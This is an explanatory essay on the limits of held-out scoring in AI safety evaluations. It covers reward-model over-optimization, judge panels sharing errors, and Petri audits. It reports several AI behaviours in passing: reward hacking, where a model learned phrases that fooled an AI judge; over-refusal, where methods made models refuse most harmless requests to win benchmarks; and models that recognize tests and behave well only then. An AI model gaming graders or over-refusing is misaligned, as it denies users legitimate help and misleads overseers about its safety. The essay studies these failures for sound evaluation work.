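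Researchers can also replace models they have already used with new ones. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register an experiment and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody can adjust the experiment to that model. They tested the idea on 20 models with 11 prompts and settings, using two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and they should have picked the later day about half the time.

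A setup that produced a false effect on one model did not produce it on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026. The first suitable model came out six days later, and six of the seven false effects disappeared on it.

Much of this success on the diary task probably reflects luck in the first result. The test had only 100 items and counted a deviation of 3 points as a false effect, although the standard error could be as large as 5 points. Of the 184 usable results in Thomas and colleagues' table for this task, 44 (24%) showed a false effect. Setups that had just produced a false effect produced another on the next model 27% of the time, which is barely more often. Fresh food diaries might therefore have worked about as well as a new model. On the review task, false effects recurred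 26% of the time, against 12% of results overall, so some setups were prone to false effects on more than one model. The method did not noticeably hide real effects. When the researchers added true differences to the diary data, tests on the next model detected them about as often as repeat tests on the same model.

For researchers who started on a random day, the median wait for a suitable model would have been 10.3 days. Evaluators testing a safety-training method would probably wait longer, because they need a model whose weights they can change. The plan should define the qualifying models precisely enough for an outsider to apply the rule. For example, the evaluators could accept the first open model with 5 to 15 billion parameters that scores between 0.05 and 0.9 (the range Chen and colleagues required) on the safety test before training.

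Models can also change or disappear during a study. In their template, Thomas and colleagues ask researchers to set a rule in advance for what to do if a developer withdraws a model. Vaccaro recommends recording the exact version and saving all inputs and outputs, since a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. With an open model, the evaluator can keep a copy of the weights.

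A new model's score on old, public test questions may reflect memory, because the questions may have been in its training data. The evaluator therefore needs questions that have stayed private or were written after the developer finished collecting training data. Sending questions to a company's hosted model also gives the company a copy, which could end up in the training data for its next model, so the questions are no longer safely hidden even if the evaluator never publishes them.

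## Why held-out scoring cannot detect a metric that measures the wrong thing

Preregistration and a sealed test set stop people from adjusting a result after they have seen it. They don't help if the scoring rule was wrong from the start, because the evaluator applies the same rule to the sealed set.

### The shared-error argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A score is the sum of the property the evaluator cares about, a systematic error in how the metric measures it, and random noise.
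2. The metric makes the same systematic error on the development set and the held-out set.
3. A search keeps whatever raises the score, whether the increase comes from the property or from the error.

If *q* is the property, *e* the systematic error and *n* the noise, then

$$\text{development score}=q+e+n_{\text{dev}},\qquad \text{held-out score}=q+e+n_{\text{held}}.$$

Subtracting one score from the other leaves only the difference in noise. Apart from luck and adaptation to the development items, the held-out gap is zero for every method, including one that raises only *e*.

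Suppose an evaluator wants a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Ideally, the evaluator would average the rates at which the model does each, but the benchmark contains only harmful requests, so its score is the share the model refuses.

| | Development score | Held-out score | Harmless requests answered | Intended property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 95% | 0.675 |
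| Method A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 95% | 0.825 |
| Method B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 30% | 0.60 |

Method B closes 83% of the headroom and Method A closes only 50%. Neither has a held-out gap, but Method B leaves the model worse than it was before training. A small gap shows that a score repeats on new material, but it isn't evidence that the score measures what the evaluator intended.

The second premise is the easiest to challenge, since a different held-out metric may share only part of the error. The gap then shows only the unshared part. If Method B gained 0.20 less from the error on the held-out set, its held-out score would be 0.70 and its gap 0.20, but it would still look as good as Method A.

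Adding more scores of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for panels of AI judges. If three judges rate a response 8, 8 and 7 out of 10, its true quality could be 8, or it could be 4 if all three are far too generous. The ratings and the disagreement between the judges are the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs outside evidence about quality or an extra assumption about the judges' errors.

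### Looking safer by refusing more

In their single-benchmark jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. For the teams that optimized HarmBench or StrongREJECT, the rejected methods scored far higher on that benchmark than the methods that passed.

| Benchmark optimized | Headroom closed by rejected methods | Headroom closed by accepted methods |
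|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 80.1% | 28.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.2% | 43.1% |

In the most extreme case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, against a minimum of 58%. A model that refuses nearly everything would probably have done well on the unseen attacks, because refusing counts as success there too. The accepted winners brought almost no average gain on the benchmarks their teams had not seen. Without the check on harmless requests, held-out scoring could have favored the worst methods.

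A model that refuses everything does resist jailbreaks, so the benchmarks measured resistance correctly. Frequent refusals might even be acceptable in a model with one narrow use. But it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of how good a fix is for a general assistant.

The same thing happened when the score came from Petri. In the week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues combined ten dimensions of safety into a score where 100 is perfect. The best accepted model scored 21.61 and the best rejected model scored 48.02. The rejected model was safer on nine of the ten dimensions. On sycophancy, it closed 64.5% of the headroom, compared with 16.7% for the accepted model. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved excessive refusals.

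Petri generates its own scenarios, so this error can persist even when the dataset, format and attack all change. The evaluator caught it by also checking whether the model had refused harmless requests in the same conversations. The search still pushed the model about as far toward refusing as the rule allowed. The accepted winner's refusal rating was slightly above the limit, and it passed only because its confidence interval just reached that limit.

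### A high score for a constant answer

In R-Judge, the benchmark that asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, the flaw follows from the formula for the main metric. The metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, π. Its score is therefore

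$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

When 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a judge that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Wang found that this score beats five of 21 real models, which scored between 0.30 and 0.57. OpenAI's o3-mini recognized 97% of the safe records, more than any other model on the panel, but scored only 0.702 because it missed many unsafe ones.

A held-out set with a different mix of safe and unsafe records would change the constant answer's score without revealing the metric's flaw. If 80% of the held-out records were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would score 0.89, and an evaluator might mistake the 0.20 increase for excellent generalization.

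Wang advises against relying on F1 alone when correct "safe" labels matter, and recommends reporting how many safe and unsafe records a model labels correctly and incorrectly. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe records, is only 0.5 for a model that gives every record the same label. Evaluators can look for such flaws in a metric before a search begins by scoring a few trivial strategies, such as refusing every request, giving every record the same label or always expressing uncertainty. If one of these outscores a real model, evaluators can see that the metric is flawed without using a held-out set.

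### Which kinds of Goodhart's law fresh data exposes

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. If the evaluator keeps the same metric, fresh data can reveal more about some of these than others.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example in a search for safety methods | Does fresh data expose it? |
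|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also selects for error | The luckiest of 150 methods wins | Only errors that change with the items |
| Extremal | The search reaches cases where the score no longer tracks the goal | Longer answers are usually better, so the search makes them absurdly long | No |
| Causal | An action raises the score without affecting the goal | Training teaches phrases that the grader likes | Only if the action depends on particular items, as memorization does |
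| Adversarial | An agent with another goal exploits the measure | An agent disguises a banned plan to get a higher score | Only if the exploit works on the development set alone |

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the extremal variant with gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds their design limit. New readings from the same type of gauge would have the same error at those speeds.

The regressional variant includes the winner's curse, but scoring the winner on new test items removes only part of the inflation in its score. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, the noise from the test items has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the systematic error varies between methods with a standard deviation of 3 points. If both are normal and independent, the highest score is on average 11.6 points too high. Scoring that method on new items removes 6.2 points. The other 5.4 points are systematic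 error that repeats on every new set, so the evaluator would probably mistake them for a real improvement.

The results can be worse if a few methods have very large errors, for example from exploiting the metric. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that equals the goal plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, the effect is weak. When extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. A search that kept finding higher scores would then tend to find worse methods.

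### Over-optimized reward models

Researchers studied this problem in chatbot training before agents began to search for safety methods. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimize the chatbot to score highly on that model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this optimization goes too far.

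Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the scores its answers received from both that model and the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

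One way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where *d* measures how far the selection moves the model's answers from their original distribution. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and then declines. They chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

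New answers would not have revealed the decline, because the small reward model was already scoring newly generated answers and would have given high scores to another batch from the same optimized model. Gao and colleagues call overfitting a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Held-out items from the same source address that case, but here the proxy was the reward model itself.

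Under their assumptions, regressional error alone could not explain the decline, because with no other error the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal error, in which the search produced answers unlike those the small model had learned from. The gold score in this experiment was also correct by definition, an advantage evaluators rarely have. With real users, the preference labels themselves can differ from what people want.

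Later work suggests that more preference data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* limits how far optimization may move the model. If data is the limiting factor, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 29%. Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid over-optimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for such methods, and a correction for answer length did not cure the problem.

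Rentschler and Roberts (2026) observed the effect with an AI judge in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a small model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it when a judge model rated its answer correct. Its true accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to repeat its answer and insist that it was the only logical conclusion. These phrases had little to do with the problem being solved, so they would probably have earned high rewards from the same judge on new problems too.

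### Holding out a different instrument

The strongest reply to the shared-error argument is that evaluators can also hold out the means of measurement. A rule-based scorer, a different judge model or a group of human raters may not make the errors that the search exploited. Method B in the first example would fail a test that included harmless requests. This reply is correct, and it explains why an audit adds more than another thousand benchmark questions would. But a new instrument helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the original.

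Experiments with groups of judges show how hard this is. Rentschler and Roberts added three judges from other model families, and accuracy still collapsed while the average reward rose. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023), groups of reward models reduced such exploitation, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs, but some exploits worked on every member. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why larger groups don't fix this. As a group grows, optimizing its average rating converges on optimizing the true reward if the members are unbiased, but converges on optimizing the wrong reward if they share a bias.

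Agreement between judges is therefore only weak evidence that their scores are right. Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement reflects only the errors that averaging can reduce, and does not measure the error that all the judges share. In their tests on real models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. On 120 mathematics problems, a panel of five overestimated the quality of the answers it chose much less than single judges did, but it chose a correct answer only 2.8 percentage points more often.

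In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two kinds of evidence about what a test measures. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same property agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different properties don't agree too closely. Both are necessary, because two tests can agree simply because they share a format or a grader.

Suppose an evaluator scores 100 training methods for deception and sycophancy, using a benchmark and an audit for each trait. A correlation of 0.6 between the deception benchmark and the deception audit is convergent evidence that both measure deception. But if the deception benchmark correlates at 0.8 with the sycophancy benchmark, both benchmarks may be measuring something else, such as a preference for cautious answers. Deception and sycophancy might also have a common cause, so the evaluator should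 read individual responses before concluding that the benchmarks are flawed.

Wang applied these ideas to agent-safety benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Across 19 models, its scores correlated at 0.72 with scores from a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for general knowledge (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests use OpenAI graders, which could have inflated the correlation. When Wang replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini, the correlation fell only to 0.67, so AgentHarm's grader probably explains little of the agreement. Wang treats the result as evidence that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, not as evidence about safety in general. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favors incompetent agents.

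The discriminant evidence for R-Judge is less favorable. Balanced accuracy prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but across 20 models it correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The score may partly measure general knowledge, although recognizing danger may also require that knowledge. Automated safety research uses capability and refusal checks for a similar purpose, because a method that makes a model more honest should not also change its arithmetic or its willingness to answer harmless questions.

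An outside check also has errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in a single check looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. They solve this by using two checks with unrelated errors, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge model. Such a pair can be hard to find. Ratings from two judge models they held out correlated at 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which are more like most safety tests.

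### How independent Petri is

In Chen and colleagues' main study, Claude Opus 4.8 powered the research agents and the monitor that approved their code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both Petri's auditor and its judge. Models from one company tend to share errors, so an agent might train a model toward a mistaken standard of honesty that the judge also applies. The auditor might also never generate the situations in which the training fails, because the agent and the auditor both miss them.

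Several features of the study reduce these risks. The trained models came from other companies, and the rules barred agents from using Claude's answers as training data, so the judge was not grading imitations of its own writing. The agents never saw audit results in the main study, so they couldn't learn the judge's tendencies. For deception, the audits showed a much smaller improvement than the benchmarks did, so Petri's results did not simply track the benchmark scores. Overall, Petri seems more independent of the benchmarks than of the researchers' judgment.

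The scoring was least independent in the experiment that used Petri to score an early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint, where the researcher, the trained model, and the usual auditor and judge were all Claude models.

Petri can run on models other than Claude. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a collaboration with a team at the UK AI Security Institute, based on Anthropic's original work. Using a different model might make the grades independent, though a change of maintainer alone does not. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to *Petri*, a set of online notes on the tool, the tests of Claude Mythos Preview used auditor models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and averaged the scores of three judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

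A second judge is most useful when someone investigates the disagreements. For a test of political even-handedness, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compared Claude's grades with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The largest difference was for Llama 4. Researchers read the responses and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Averaging the two graders' scores would have hidden the reason for the difference.

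Chen and colleagues could run a similar check, without any new training or audits, by having other companies' models regrade the saved conversations. Human ratings of a sample would be stronger evidence. For deception, the judge's grade improved from 7.5 to 5.7. If human grades for the same conversations improved only from 7.5 to 6.9, two-thirds of the apparent gain would be the judge's error. The sample has to include conversations with the winning model, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary responses may misgrade those produced by a search.

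People can also share an error. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. More raters watching the same video might have made the same mistake, but a sensor on the ball could have shown that the hand wasn't holding it.

### Failures that nobody has measured

Even a different instrument can only measure something the evaluator has thought of. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in the most advanced models, or seemed too minor in weaker ones to justify a test. Agents can't optimize against such a failure, and evaluators can't hold out a test for it. A training method might also cause a new failure while fixing a known one. The capability checks in the main study covered only knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so damage to other abilities could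 go unnoticed.

Some known failures are also too slow or too rare for these tests to detect. A problem that appears only after a model has worked as an agent for days won't show up in a five-turn conversation. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 10,000, an audit of 548 conversations, the number in the larger searches, has only about a 5% chance of including a dangerous one.

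A model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them could pass every benchmark and audit, even if the benchmarks and audits otherwise have very different errors. Chen and colleagues' check for such recognition relied on the judge to find signs of it in the audit conversations, so a model that recognized a test without showing it would still pass.
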